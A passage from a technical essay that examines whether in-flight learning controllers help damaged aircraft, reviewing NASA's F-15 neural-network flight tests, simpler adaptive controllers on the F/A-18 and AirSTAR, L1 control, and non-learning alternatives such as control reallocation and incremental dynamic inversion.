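The controller predicts the roll rate, compares the prediction with the measurement to estimate σ, and subtracts a filtered version of the estimate from the pilot's command. A constant a sets how quickly the filter lets changes through. If the estimate is almost instantaneous, the healthy aircraft can tolerate a delay of up to π/(2a) seconds. With a = 10 this is 0.16 seconds, about three times the F-15's delay, and making the estimate still faster doesn't reduce it. In this sense, the speed of estimation is separate from robustness to delay. But a larger a, which lets corrections through sooner, does reduce the delay the aircraft can tolerate.

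Critics object that little adaptation is left in such a controller. In the one-axis example, as the estimate becomes instantaneous, the whole scheme reduces to

u = r − (a/10)p + a∫(r − p/5)dt

This is a conventional controller with fixed gains on the roll rate and the accumulated error, which an engineer could have written without a learning rule. It copes well with the damage. With a = 10 and a sudden stick movement to r = 1, the damaged aircraft falls behind its target by at most 0.54 degrees per second and then catches up. But like the integral term described earlier, the controller learns nothing about the weaker controls, so the aircraft falls behind again after every new stick movement.

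Supporters of L1 control can reply that a predictable response matters more in an emergency than a remembered gain, and that the method gives designers a systematic way to choose the filter. Real versions estimate several quantities at once, and they are not exactly linear because the computer's update rate limits how fast the estimates can change. If the critics are right, good results in L1 flight trials would be evidence for well-designed fixed controllers at least as much as for learning.

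## The F-15 flight tests

NASA's 2006 flights are the most direct test of the adaptation argument. Pilots flew the same aircraft with the same simulated failure, first with learning off and then with it on. In *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, a set of slides about the project, Bosworth says the project aimed to reduce the skill and luck a crew needs to survive.

The team also had to meet a Congressional milestone by showing that learning improved a failed aircraft by one flying-qualities level. The levels group the Cooper-Harper ratings that test pilots give, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings below 4 are level 1, ratings from 4 to 6 are level 2, and a 7 falls in level 3.

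### The aircraft and its simulated failures

The test aircraft, the NF-15B, was a two-seat, pre-production F-15. Its canards came from the tail of an F-18. If the canards stay still, the aircraft is unstable, because a rising nose gives them more lift, which pushes the nose up further. The flight computer therefore turns them as the angle of attack changes to cancel this effect.

The team created the first failure by multiplying this canard response by a number. At 1 the canards behave normally, and at 0 they stay still. A negative multiplier turns them the wrong way, so they add to the instability. The 2006 flights used multipliers down to −0.5, and later flights went down to −1.75. The network could not correct the canards, because the controller adjusts pitch only through the stabilators at the tail.

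For the second failure, the computer froze the left stabilator at its trim position (the angle that kept the aircraft level) or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. With the 4-degree failure, the right stabilator had to move 3 degrees further and each aileron more than 5 degrees to rebalance the aircraft. After that, all three versions responded almost identically to small stick movements. The team ruled out larger failures because a sudden return to the conventional controller would have jolted the aircraft too much.

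The aircraft remained flyable without the network in every failure the team tested. The project's pilots and engineers write in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that they did not try to find the limits of what the system could achieve. The flights could therefore show whether learning made a damaged aircraft easier to fly, but not whether it would keep one flying when the existing controller could not.

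### Tasks and ratings

In 2006, two pilots rated the aircraft on eight flights at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. In the formation task, they flew beside an F-18, two aircraft widths away, and kept a wingtip missile launcher lined up with part of its canopy. In the tracking task, they stayed 1,000 to 1,500 feet behind an F-18 through a steady 3g turn. The aim was to hold the gunsight within 5 mils of the target, about 5 to 7 feet at that distance, for three-quarters of the time.

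Both tasks had two parts. In gross acquisition, the pilot deliberately moved off position and then returned quickly. In fine tracking, he held the position precisely. The pilots gave each part a Cooper-Harper rating. They also rated the tendency to pilot-induced oscillation on a separate scale from 1 to 6, where 4 means that oscillations develop but do not grow and 5 means that they grow.

The pilots always flew the undamaged aircraft first, then the aircraft with the failure but without the network, then with both. Sometimes they added a fourth run after sharp stick movements meant to train the network. They selected the failure and the network on a cockpit display, so they knew which configuration they were flying. They had also just practised with the failure by the time the network came on. Any bias in the ratings from the fixed order probably favoured the network.

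When nothing had failed, the network did not make the aircraft fly noticeably worse, and neither turbulence nor sensor noise disrupted its learning. However, so few flights can't reveal the very rare faults that matter most on healthy aircraft.

### The destabilised aircraft

The network did best against the canard failure. With a multiplier of −0.5, Pilot A's fine-tracking rating in formation worsened from 2 to 3 and his oscillation rating from 1 to 4. The network returned both to their original values. Pilot B's results were less clear. With the network, his fine-tracking rating improved from 4 to 2, but his gross-acquisition rating worsened from 3 to 4. In the 3g turn he found pitch control slightly better and sideways control worse.

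These differences are small partly because the failure was mild. It destabilised the real aircraft less than the simulator had predicted, and the integral terms in the fixed controller compensated for much of the remaining effect. The team wrote that this made the network's full contribution hard to determine, and changed the software to allow larger failures.

Bosworth reported the results in 2008 as stability margins. A pilot moved the stick back and forth at a steadily rising frequency, a manoeuvre called a frequency sweep. The engineers then calculated the margins by combining the aircraft's measured response with a mathematical model of the controller.

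The gain margin in these tests is how far the gain can fall before the control loop becomes unstable. An unstable aircraft needs constant correction, so the loop fails if its gain is too low as well as if it is too high. The canard failure lowers the effective gain and brings the aircraft closer to the lower limit. In the table, a margin of 1.7 decibels (dB) means that the gain could fall by 18 per cent, and 5.0 dB means 44 per cent.

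| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, learning off | Phase margin, learning on | Low-frequency gain margin, off | Low-frequency gain margin, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | not flown | 0.6 dB | not flown |

At −1.5, the network restored almost all the phase margin lost to the failure. This is the programme's strongest result. The controller had no measurement of its stability margin and no information about the canards.

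The improvement is smaller when measured as tolerable delay. The network raised the loop's gain, which made the loop faster, so the same delay produced more phase lag. From Bosworth's figures, the aircraft at −1.5 could tolerate about 0.15 seconds of extra delay without learning and 0.21 seconds with it.

At −1.75 the aircraft was barely stable without the network, so learning could help most at this setting. When Bosworth wrote his paper, the team had flown at this setting only with learning off. The pilots had also not finished the formation and tracking tasks for the larger failures. As a result, his paper includes stability margins but no handling ratings at −1.5, where the network made a large difference to stability. At −0.5, where the pilots did give ratings, the phase margin was practically the same with and without the network.

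The margins also apply to a network that had already been trained a good deal. Before each sweep, the pilot flew stick raps and doublets (quick movements one way and then the other), captures of set pitch and bank angles, full rolls, and turns at 3g and 4g. The sweep then changed the weights considerably. At its fast end the aircraft could not keep up with the stick, and the network adjusted its weights to reduce the resulting error. Bosworth calculated the margins from the average weights during the sweep, so they include the effects of learning caused by the measurement. They do not show how stable the aircraft was in the first seconds after the failure.

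### Weights that did not settle

Ideally the weights would have stopped changing once the network had corrected for the failure. The weight on the present pitch error behaved much as the designers wanted, changing roughly in proportion to the size of the failure. But after the larger failures, the weights on the accumulated pitch error and the angle of attack kept changing.

To see what more flying would do, the team repeated the frequency sweep at −1.5 without resetting the network. The weights changed again, and the main pitch weight reached its limit of −0.5. The aircraft followed its target more closely, but the loop's gain rose further. This reduced the high-frequency margin, leaving less room for further increases in gain, and the calculated response began to show a peak at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warned that if the gain kept rising, the aircraft's structure could eventually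 start to vibrate.

Pilots don't normally fly frequency sweeps, but Bosworth thought that gusts, a sharp turn to avoid a collision or abrupt manoeuvres after a failure might affect the learning in a similar way. An emergency could easily include all of these.

Even with the higher gain, the aircraft did not match its target, the response of the reference model, closely enough to meet the project's standard. The standard was an envelope within which pilots can't tell the two responses apart. The aircraft's response strayed well outside the envelope without learning and came closer with it. Getting inside would have required more gain, which would have reduced the high-frequency margin. The learning rule could not balance a closer match against a smaller margin, because it reacted to a loss of margin only after oscillations had begun. Bosworth suggested including the margin in the rule or relaxing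 the target after a failure.

### The frozen stabilator

A frozen stabilator is closer to the jammed surfaces that feature in arguments for adaptive control, and here the network did not help consistently. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes give these fine-tracking ratings for formation flight. Where Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately, the pitch rating comes first:

| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, off | Pilot A, on | Pilot B, off | Pilot B, on |
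|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| −2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| −4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

The two 7s are the worst ratings in the tests. In both cases Pilot B went into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In the −2° case his oscillation rating rose from 2 without the network to 5 for roll with it, and a 5 means the oscillation was growing. The milestone required an improvement of one level, but with the stabilator frozen at trim, the network made Pilot B's handling one level worse.

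Results in the 3g turn were equally mixed. With the stabilator at trim, Pilot A's gross-acquisition rating improved from 5 to 3, but his fine-tracking rating stayed at 4. At −4° his fine-tracking rating worsened from 4 to 5, then improved to 3 after he flew the training manoeuvres. Pilot B's fine-tracking rating at −2° worsened from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll.

The network reduced some of the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll. With only one stabilator working, pulling the stick back produced more roll than pitch. In Pilot A's −2° flight, the network cut this roll by about 30 per cent near the frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly. It also made the aircraft respond faster in pitch. Pilot A said that the sluggishness was gone and that he could no longer feel the coupling.

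Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues had predicted a benefit of this kind before the flights. In their simulation of a stabilator frozen 4 degrees from trim, the network reduced the vertical disturbance during a roll by about 40 per cent. But the simulation used stick movements fixed in advance, so it could not have produced a pilot-induced oscillation, which requires a pilot who reacts to the aircraft.

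### How the network caused the oscillation

After the flights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a linear model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. They traced most of the unusual roll response to the weight applied to the roll command in the pitch network. That weight was meant to stop the nose from moving when the pilot rolled the aircraft.

To counter unwanted pitching, the weight added a pitch command whenever the pilot moved the stick sideways. Only the right stabilator could carry out that command, and moving one stabilator also rolls the aircraft, so the pitch correction disturbed the roll. When the researchers set the weight to zero in the model, the roll response looked normal again, but the unwanted pitching returned.

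The model also suggested a better remedy. In the −2° case, changing the roll network's weight on its own command from −0.15 to −0.5, the limit, restored the desired roll response with no apparent drawback. Adaptation could have made this change and corrected the problem the network had created, but it never did.

A dead zone had kept the weight from adapting. Formation flying mostly involves pitch, and the roll errors during the task were small. They stayed inside the dead zone for this weight even while the aircraft was oscillating, so the weight hardly changed after the initial jolt of the failure. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the dead zone was too large, although a smaller one might make the network too sensitive.

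Pilot B's −4° flight had a similar pitch weight but no roll oscillation, because the roll weight had moved far enough to compensate. It may have moved that far because the larger failure jolted the aircraft more at the start, which would have kept the roll error outside the dead zone for longer. The same pilot flew nearly the same damaged aircraft three times, and whether it oscillated depended on which weights the network had learned.

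### The pilots learned too

When Pilot A first flew with the stabilator frozen at trim and the network off, he described a "real huge PIO tendency" and said he had to be very careful with the stick. He rated gross acquisition 6 and fine tracking 5. A fault in one channel of the flight control system then ended the flight before he could try the network. On a later flight with the same failure and the network still off, he rated both tasks 3.

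Recordings show that the pilots had unconsciously learned to compensate for the failure by moving the stick diagonally, which cancelled the roll that came with each pitch command. This improved Pilot A's ratings by two to three points. With a frozen stabilator, the network never improved a formation rating by more than one point.

*Development and Flight Testing* reports that the network raised Pilot A's rating from level 2 to level 1 compared with his first flight, but made no difference compared with his second. The improvement over the first flight includes the effect of the pilot's practice, so only the comparison with the second is fair, and it shows no benefit in the ratings.

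Standard methods for predicting handling qualities did not account for this ability to compensate. One method, using data from a frequency sweep in flight, predicted an average Cooper-Harper rating of 8.4 for the aircraft with a stabilator frozen at trim and no network. The pilots' actual ratings ranged from 3 to 6. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes call these ratings "disappointingly benign" because they left the network little to improve.

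The pilot's adaptation also interfered with the network's. A diagonal stick movement changes the pitch and roll commands together, so two of the network's inputs no longer vary independently. Bosworth's slides list the interaction between pilot and network adaptation as an open issue.

The team recommended using guest pilots who had not already flown with the smaller failures, so that the ratings would reflect first impressions. That would be a better test, since a crew whose aircraft has just been damaged has had no practice either. The team also concluded that, if pilots can adapt to coupling, designing to avoid oscillations may matter more for a safe return home than removing the coupling. The exception is a pilot who has to keep manoeuvring, for instance after being hit in air combat.

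### The redesigned network

Burken and colleagues changed five things for Generation 2a. First, they stopped feeding the network the output of the conventional error correction and gave it the target motions and the sensor readings instead.

They also replaced the 23 separate dead zones with one for each axis. In one of the Generation 2 flights with an oscillation, the dead zone for the first roll weight had blocked almost all the error signal, while the one for the sixth had let almost all of it through, so some weights adapted while others that should have changed with them did not. In Generation 2a, all the roll weights started to adapt when the roll-rate error passed 2 degrees per second.

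The third change slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres. The adaptation gain G became

Ĝ = G / (1 + B_aᵀRB_a)

where B_a is the list of inputs, as before, and R sets how strongly each of them slows the learning. In the earlier one-gain example with γ = 2, the effective learning rate was 2r², so large stick inputs made the loop much less tolerant of delay. With the new formula and R = 1, the effective rate is 2r²/(1 + r²). It can never exceed 2, however hard the pilot pulls, so the loop can always tolerate at least 0.21 seconds of delay.

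The fourth change was to multiply every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so that unneeded weights would shrink toward zero. This protects against slow drift but also gradually erases what the network has learned. With a factor of 0.999, for example, a weight that received no further training would halve in about nine seconds. Finally, the yaw network now learned from errors in the sideslip angle, the sideways angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air, instead of from the yaw damper's rudder command.

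The team then flew all three versions with the left stabilator frozen at trim. In one manoeuvre the pilot rolled from one bank angle to another and stopped. The largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without learning, about the same or worse with Generation 2, and 7 with Generation 2a. Pilots never repeat their stick movements exactly, so Burken and colleagues also compared the mean and spread of the errors in roll and pitch. Both were smallest with Generation 2a.

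The average fine-tracking ratings in formation were 4 without learning, 5 with Generation 2 and 3 with Generation 2a. An average of 4 is level 2 and an average of 3 is level 1, so on this measure the redesigned network achieved the one-level improvement that the original milestone required.

The difference was a single point, and Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The first two averages match the 2006 ratings if the 4 includes the 5 that Pilot A gave without practice and the 5 includes Pilot B's 7 for roll. Without Pilot A's first attempt, the average with no learning would be 3.5, half a point worse than Generation 2a. On a later flight, Generation 2 received a 3 for fine tracking and Generation 2a a 2. The ratings vary too much between pilots and flights to establish a one-point difference. The reduction in roll error is better evidence because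 it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Tuning for known failures

The redesign was good engineering, but it weakens the test as evidence about unforeseen damage. The team worked out why Generation 2 could not cope with a frozen stabilator, changed the network and showed that it succeeded on the same failure. Burken and colleagues wrote that they could have used more simulation and flight tests to adjust the old dead zones for this case, but that nobody should design a network around one specific failure. A stronger test would have used a failure the designers had not seen before finalizing the design.

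Generation 2 had also needed adjustments of this kind before it flew with a failure. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) describes problems with combining dynamic inversion and an adaptive network when control surfaces fail. The original design used dynamic inversion for pitch, roll and yaw. To produce a clean roll, it added the amount of yaw that was right for an undamaged aircraft. With one stabilator frozen, this yaw increased the coupling, which the network did not remove. The team achieved acceptable handling only after replacing the yaw part of the design with the conventional yaw damper.

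The network also needed explicit links between the axes before it could reduce the coupling, and the engineers had to choose its inputs carefully. They did much of the tuning in a simulator with a pilot at the controls, because the usual linear models weren't enough. *Development and Flight Testing* concludes that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure."

According to Larson and colleagues, the limiter that protected the aircraft from a runaway network was also tuned to known failures, with separate settings for each type and size of failure, much like a gain table. They fed the recorded stick movements from a Generation 2a flight into the simulator, and the simulated aircraft behaved almost exactly as the real one had. That is good reason to trust the simulator for a stabilator frozen at trim. None of the flights involved real damage, such as a torn wing,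 which would change the airflow in ways that the programme never modelled.

One of the team's lessons bears on whether the aircraft needed a learning controller at all. An early version of the fixed controller had a much higher gain, and in simulation it handled the failures well with only a minor contribution from the network. The engineers had to lower the gain because the controller might have made the structure vibrate. After that, the aircraft was much less robust to failures and the network played a much larger part. The network's contribution therefore depended on how much gain the airframe allowed the fixed controller to use.

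## Other flight tests, and whether simpler controllers do as well

An adaptive controller doesn't need a neural network, and a controller can handle some damage without learning. To show that learning helps, a flight test has to compare the learning controller with a good fixed one on the same failure. The test also has to include an adaptive controller without a neural network to show that the network matters. NASA's F-15 flights included a fixed controller but no simpler adaptive one.

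### A tailless aircraft and a guided bomb

The US Air Force flew a learning network on the X-36, a remotely piloted, reduced-scale model of a tailless fighter, years before NASA engaged its Generation 2 network on the F-15. Most aircraft have a fin that keeps the nose pointing into the airflow. The X-36 had to do this with its control surfaces and engine nozzle, so the failure of one surface mattered more.

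According to NASA, the X-36 completed 31 research flights in 1997, and the Air Force then paid Boeing to fly it with software called RESTORE. The software flew twice, in December 1998 according to Airfighters (2006). Van Oort's Delft doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Backstepping Control and Safety Analysis for Modern Fighter Aircraft* (2011), describes RESTORE as an adaptive network combined with dynamic inversion, as in the F-15's Generation 2. Van Oort writes that the flights helped to validate simulation results. Two flights could sample only a few failures, so they show that the design worked in the air but little about how far it could be trusted.

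Adaptive control has reached production in at least one weapon. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. IEEE Control Systems Society's *Robust Adaptive Control for the Joint Direct Attack Munition* (2019) describes how Boeing added an adaptive controller to a robust fixed one, starting with the 500-pound bomb. The adaptive part corrects for uncertainty in the bomb's mass and in the airflow around the warhead. On a later laser-guided production version, the adaptive part engages only if the bomb starts to deviate from normal behaviour. This design allowed Boeing to put a new sensor on the nose without expensive wind-tunnel tests.

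So manufacturers have put in-flight adaptation into production, but Boeing did it to save time and money in development, not for the reason the adaptation argument gives. The designers also knew that mass and airflow would vary, and the only unknown was by how much. A fault in the adaptive part could still kill people on the ground, but the bomb carries no crew.

### Simple adaptive controllers on the F/A-18

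In 2009 NASA asked industry and universities for ideas for adaptive-control flight tests, and simplicity was one of the main themes in the replies. Every extra input, integrator and tuning constant gives engineers more to check. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, therefore started with a fixed dynamic inversion controller on an F/A-18 fighter and added as little adaptation as they could. They flew three versions, none with a neural network:

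- **The simplest** adjusted one number for pitch and one for roll. Each number multiplied the measured rotation rate, so learning could make the aircraft resist rotation more or less strongly.
- **The middle version** adjusted the same two numbers, with a damping term and a formula that slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres, much like the one in the F-15's Generation 2a.
- **The most complex** added an adjustable correction to each axis, which could push the nose up or roll the aircraft whatever the rotation rate.

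Even the most complex version adjusted only about four numbers, compared with the F-15 network's 23 weights.

In one test the aircraft pitched whenever the pilot moved the stick sideways. Three pilots flew in trail behind another aircraft and lined up a mark on their display with its wingtip. With the fixed controller, all three rated the manoeuvre into position as level 2, and Pilot B gave it a 6. With the most complex adaptive version, his rating was within one point of his rating for the healthy aircraft. For holding the position precisely, the pilots gave that version the same ratings as they gave the healthy aircraft with the fixed controller.

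However, the way the team simulated this failure put the fixed controller at a disadvantage. They added the sideways stick movement to the fixed controller's pitch target but left the adaptive part's target unchanged. The unwanted pitching was therefore part of what the fixed controller was supposed to produce, and a higher gain would only have made it follow the wrong target more closely. After real damage, the pitching would have been an error relative to the target, and the fixed controller would have corrected at least some of it.

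When the team also froze the left stabilator, the adaptive versions barely improved the pilots' ratings. Pilot D gave all four controllers identical scores for holding position. Pilot C's score improved by one point with the simplest adaptive version but not with the other two, because their pitch control took more effort. Yet all three adaptive versions greatly reduced the error in roll, so a smaller tracking error did not reliably mean the aircraft was easier to fly.

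Pilots found a frozen stabilator fairly mild on both the F-15 and the F/A-18, possibly because it mostly produces roll when the pilot commands pitch. Schaefer and colleagues report that an earlier Air Force study on an F-16 found that pitching caused by roll commands harms handling three times as much as an equal amount of roll caused by pitch commands.

*Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes a test in the same programme that reduced the aircraft's natural damping by 80 per cent in pitch and 117 per cent in roll. A cut of more than 100 per cent means that the air speeds up a roll instead of slowing it. In the one-axis example, the −2p in the equation would become +0.34p. The adaptive numbers also multiply the rotation rate, so they could cancel this change. The test is therefore a fair check of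 whether the learning works, but an easy one for a controller meant to handle unexpected changes.

All three adaptive versions made it easier for the pilots to get into position. Pilot B, flying the fixed controller with the pitch failure, worked so hard that he lost too much speed to attempt the precise part of the task. For the pilots who completed that part, the adaptive versions brought little or no improvement with the pitch failure and mixed results with the roll failure. The extra complexity barely changed the ratings with the pitch failure.

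The middle version also caused a severe pilot-induced oscillation. Pilot A was following another aircraft with the roll failure active, and the swirling air from that aircraft's wingtip pushed steadily on one side of his own. The adaptive number had already reached the value that cancelled the failure. The steady push drove it back to zero, which brought the failure back. It then drove the number to an equal value of the opposite sign, which doubled the failure's effect. The team repeated the task, and the published ratings come from the second attempt, in which the pilot flew less aggressively. Hanson and colleagues suggest filtering out steady errors before they reach the learning rule, since this filtering had worked in pitch.

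The team also checked whether the controllers harmed the handling of a healthy aircraft. The simplest version kept level 1 handling. The most complex version generally did best with failures, but it made the undamaged aircraft worse. Pilot A, the only pilot to fly all the versions in this test, gave it a 5 for moving into position and complained of overshoots. The team thought that turning on a setting they had deliberately switched off in pitch would fix this, and it helped in simulation.

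Schaefer and colleagues put the improvement at roughly 50 per cent by their own measure, which averaged the ratings for precise tracking in the coupling and stabilator tests. Nobody flew the F-15's network on the F/A-18, so the two programmes can't be ranked. But the F/A-18 results show that adaptation can improve handling after some failures without a neural network.

NASA used the same F/A-18 to test an even simpler algorithm for its Space Launch System rocket. According to *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*, the algorithm multiplies the gain of the whole attitude control system by one adjustable number and became part of the rocket's baseline autopilot design. The X-15's adaptive controller also worked by changing gains, so even a single adjustable number needs careful checking.

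### Fixed and adaptive control on AirSTAR

NASA's AirSTAR programme came closer to directly comparing a learning controller with a good fixed one. Its aircraft was a jet-powered, 5.5 per cent scale model of an airliner, with a wingspan of 6.5 feet and a take-off weight of 54 pounds. A pilot flew it from a cockpit on the ground. At that scale, it rotates 4.26 times as fast as the full-size aircraft, which leaves the pilot and the controller less time to react.

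In September 2010, Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky compared a robust fixed controller with the same controller plus an adaptive part (*Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*). They first added delay to the loop, 0.005 seconds at a time, until the aircraft became unstable. The fixed controller tolerated 0.070 seconds and the adaptive one 0.065, equivalent to about 0.30 and 0.28 seconds on a full-size aircraft. The difference is one step in a single test, so the result is better evidence that the two were similarly robust than that adaptation made the loop less robust.

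They then removed the aircraft's natural stability in pitch and its damping in roll, in stages. They did this by using half the elevator to destabilise the aircraft, which left the controller with half its pitch control.

| Stability and damping removed | Fixed controller | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Followed commands, with some overshoot | Less overshoot in pitch, but the pilot reported an oscillation in roll |
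| 75% | Oscillation in roll | Larger oscillation in roll |
| 100% | Pilot stopped the test | Pilot stopped the test, after larger oscillations |

The adaptive controller flew in rougher air, which may account for some of its larger oscillations. When the team repeated one manoeuvre in smooth air with no failure, the adaptive controller followed commands with less control-surface movement than the fixed controller. But adaptation did not extend the range of failures the pilot could fly through in these tests. One of the adaptive controller's internal estimates also drifted, although the design included a dead zone and projection to prevent this. Gregory and colleagues recommended more tuning.

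L1 adaptive control did better on the same aircraft. The pilot first flew with the L1 controller in March 2010, for about 14 minutes. The University of Illinois' *March ’10 Deployment* reports that he could fly the required pattern satisfactorily with the aircraft's natural stability reduced to zero, and that in the last test two elevator segments on the left were also locked.

The team later used a simulated landing as a harder test. The pilot started 100 feet up and 90 feet to one side of a virtual runway, and had to swerve to its centre before touching down. Gregory, Xargay and colleagues report in *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law* that the Cooper-Harper rating was 3 for the healthy aircraft, 5 with 100 per cent of the stability and damping removed, and 7 with 125 per cent removed. In the last case the pilot landed safely but could not meet the standard for an adequate landing.

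Without feedback, when the stick moved the surfaces directly, the same pilot task received a rating of 4 for the healthy aircraft and 10, which means loss of control, at 100 per cent. This comparison shows the value of feedback but not of adaptation, since a fixed controller also uses feedback. Gregory and colleagues add that L1's ratings were among the best of all the controllers in the project. That is more relevant, although the critics' objection to L1 applies to it too.

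The L1 team also had to give up some robustness for performance. They let faster changes through the filter so that the aircraft would follow commands more precisely near a stall, and the total delay it could tolerate fell from 0.146 to 0.116 seconds, as the theory predicts. Airport Technology reports later trials with test pilots, including touch-and-go landings with and without failures, and quotes a member of the team as saying that handling stayed "quite consistent across failure configurations."

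More recent designs also keep a fixed controller beneath the adaptive one. *An L1 Adaptive Control Augmentation for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Vehicle* (Patterson, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023) adds L1 to a robust controller for an aircraft that takes off vertically and then flies on its wings. The robust controller stabilises the aircraft in all its flight modes, and L1 compensates for effects missing from the models.

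### Controllers that do not learn

A robust fixed controller needs no information about a failure when it happens, but its designers have to decide beforehand how much change to allow for. In the one-axis aircraft example, suppose the controller adds K times the roll-rate error to the pilot's command. With K = 0, losing half the control effect reduces the final roll rate from 5 degrees per second to 2.5. Without any learning, the damaged aircraft reaches 4.3 degrees per second with K = 1 and 4.8 with K = 4.

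The same gain acts on the healthy aircraft, whose controls are twice as strong. The healthy aircraft's loop can tolerate a delay of 0.18 seconds with K = 1, but only 0.04 seconds with K = 4. Van Oort adds that a controller robust enough for most failures may not exist, and that if one does, it is not guaranteed to handle several failures at once.

Still, a conventional aircraft can survive severe damage. Van Oort describes an F-15 that lost a wing in a collision over the Negev desert in 1983. A spray of fuel hid the damage. The pilot used the afterburner to stop the aircraft rolling and kept his speed up, which allowed the fuselage and the remaining surfaces to produce enough lift. He landed at about twice the normal speed and stopped 20 feet from the end of the runway.

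**Reallocation** divides the work of a failed surface among those that still move. Suppose each degree of stabilator movement produces one unit of pitch and half a unit of roll, with the left and right stabilators rolling the aircraft in opposite directions. Suppose also that each degree of aileron movement produces one unit of roll. If the left stabilator jams in neutral and the pilot wants two units of pitch, the right stabilator has to move 2 degrees. This causes one unit of unwanted roll, which the ailerons cancel by moving 1 degree. A computer can calculate these movements immediately if it has data on which surface has jammed and at what angle.

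A position sensor on the actuator can supply that information for a jammed surface, though not for a damaged wing. Reallocation also fails when the remaining surfaces reach the ends of their travel.

In 1999 the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet became the first production military aircraft with a control law that reconfigures itself after a failure. Van Oort says that the law covers only one case, a failed stabilator, which engineers designed to lock in its neutral position when it fails. Handling remains excellent afterwards. NASA later tested a similar failure, a frozen stabilator, on both its test aircraft, and learning gave mixed results. When designers can foresee a failure and a sensor can detect it, a planned response is a strong alternative to learning.

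**Engine thrust** is useful when no control surface works, but engines respond slowly, and NASA's gain-scheduled thrust controller worked only if the type of failure was known. On the El Al 747, thrust would have been little use for steering because both remaining engines were on the left wing. Bosworth listed combining thrust control with adaptive control among NASA's research plans for the F/A-18.

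**Incremental dynamic inversion** replaces most of the aircraft model with a measurement of the current acceleration. The controller compares this with the desired acceleration and calculates only the change in command needed to remove the difference.

In the earlier example of dynamic inversion, with the aircraft rolling at 3 degrees per second and the control effect down from 10 to 5, a command of 1 gave an acceleration of −1 instead of 4. An incremental controller that still uses the old control effect of 10 divides this gap of 5 by 10 and adds the result, 0.5, to the command. The acceleration rises to −6 + 5 × 1.5 = 1.5, and the gap falls to 2.5. If the roll rate hardly changes, the gap halves again at each step, and the command approaches the correct value of 2. At 80 steps a second, most of the correction would take about a twentieth of a second, if the surfaces could move that fast.

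This controller never learns that the controls are weak, but it corrects so quickly that it hardly needs to. It does need the correct sign of the control effect and a rough estimate of its size. If the real effect is more than twice the estimate, each correction overshoots by more than the original gap, and the loop becomes unstable. If the real effect has the opposite sign, each correction widens the gap.

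It also depends on a clean and timely measurement of acceleration. If the reading is one cycle old, the controller keeps correcting an error it has already corrected, and even the healthy aircraft oscillates without end, like the delayed loop at the start with k = 1. Adding the correction to the command that was in effect when the reading was taken, rather than to the latest command, fixes this. Neither version can help once a control surface has reached its limit.

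### Identifying the damaged aircraft

Researchers at Delft have developed a different kind of online learning, in which the computer estimates a physical model of the aircraft during flight. The numbers in this model represent physical quantities that an engineer can check, such as the force a surface produces at a given angle. Van Oort argues that many neural-network designs have trouble converging and produce an opaque model.

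His method divides the range of flight conditions into boxes, fits a simple model in each and blends neighbouring models. The computer stores the models, so it doesn't have to relearn them when the aircraft returns to the same speed and angle. Damage may also require new terms in the equations. For example, an aircraft that has lost part of one wing may start to roll when its nose rises. The computer therefore chooses from a list of candidate terms, adding the one that most reduces the model's error, then the next, until a preset criterion is met.

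A model of this kind could also show the crew which speeds are still safe. Van Oort points out that the El Al pilots did not know this, and that the 747 rolled sharply to the right when they slowed to land. He worked out a way to calculate these limits from a model, but it was too slow to run in flight.

The method finds the right model only if the list includes the right terms and the aircraft's motion is varied enough. Even with a term missing, the controller may still follow commands well if the remaining error is small. Van Oort tested all this in simulation. In one comparison, a controller with a separate identifier followed commands better than one whose parameters changed directly in response to tracking errors, and both did better than a non-adaptive design after failures.

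Identification may be too slow for some uses. *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles* (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2020), a set of slides, concentrates on direct adaptation because a missile has to respond very quickly.

In the 1990s an Air Force programme developed a "self-designing" controller that built a mathematical model of the aircraft in flight and calculated new gains from it. Hanson and colleagues list its tests on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, among the few adaptive-control trials on full-size piloted aircraft. NASA's later Learn-to-Fly project aimed to replace much of the usual wind-tunnel work with modelling in flight. *L1 adaptive control within Learn-to-Fly* explains that an L1 controller provides robustness while the model is still very uncertain. It would make sense to do the same after damage, using a robust controller to keep the aircraft flying until the computer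 has enough data for a reliable model.

These methods need online learning, so their successes support part of the adaptation argument, but not the claim that the learner should be a neural network.

### Learned controllers since 2020

Neural-Fly, a drone controller that Caltech researchers published in 2022, uses a neural network that stays fixed in flight. The researchers trained the network on 12 minutes of flight data from several wind speeds, and it converts the drone's measurements into a few signals useful for describing wind forces in general. During flight, the controller learns only how much weight to give each signal, much as the F-15's controller learned weights for its inputs.

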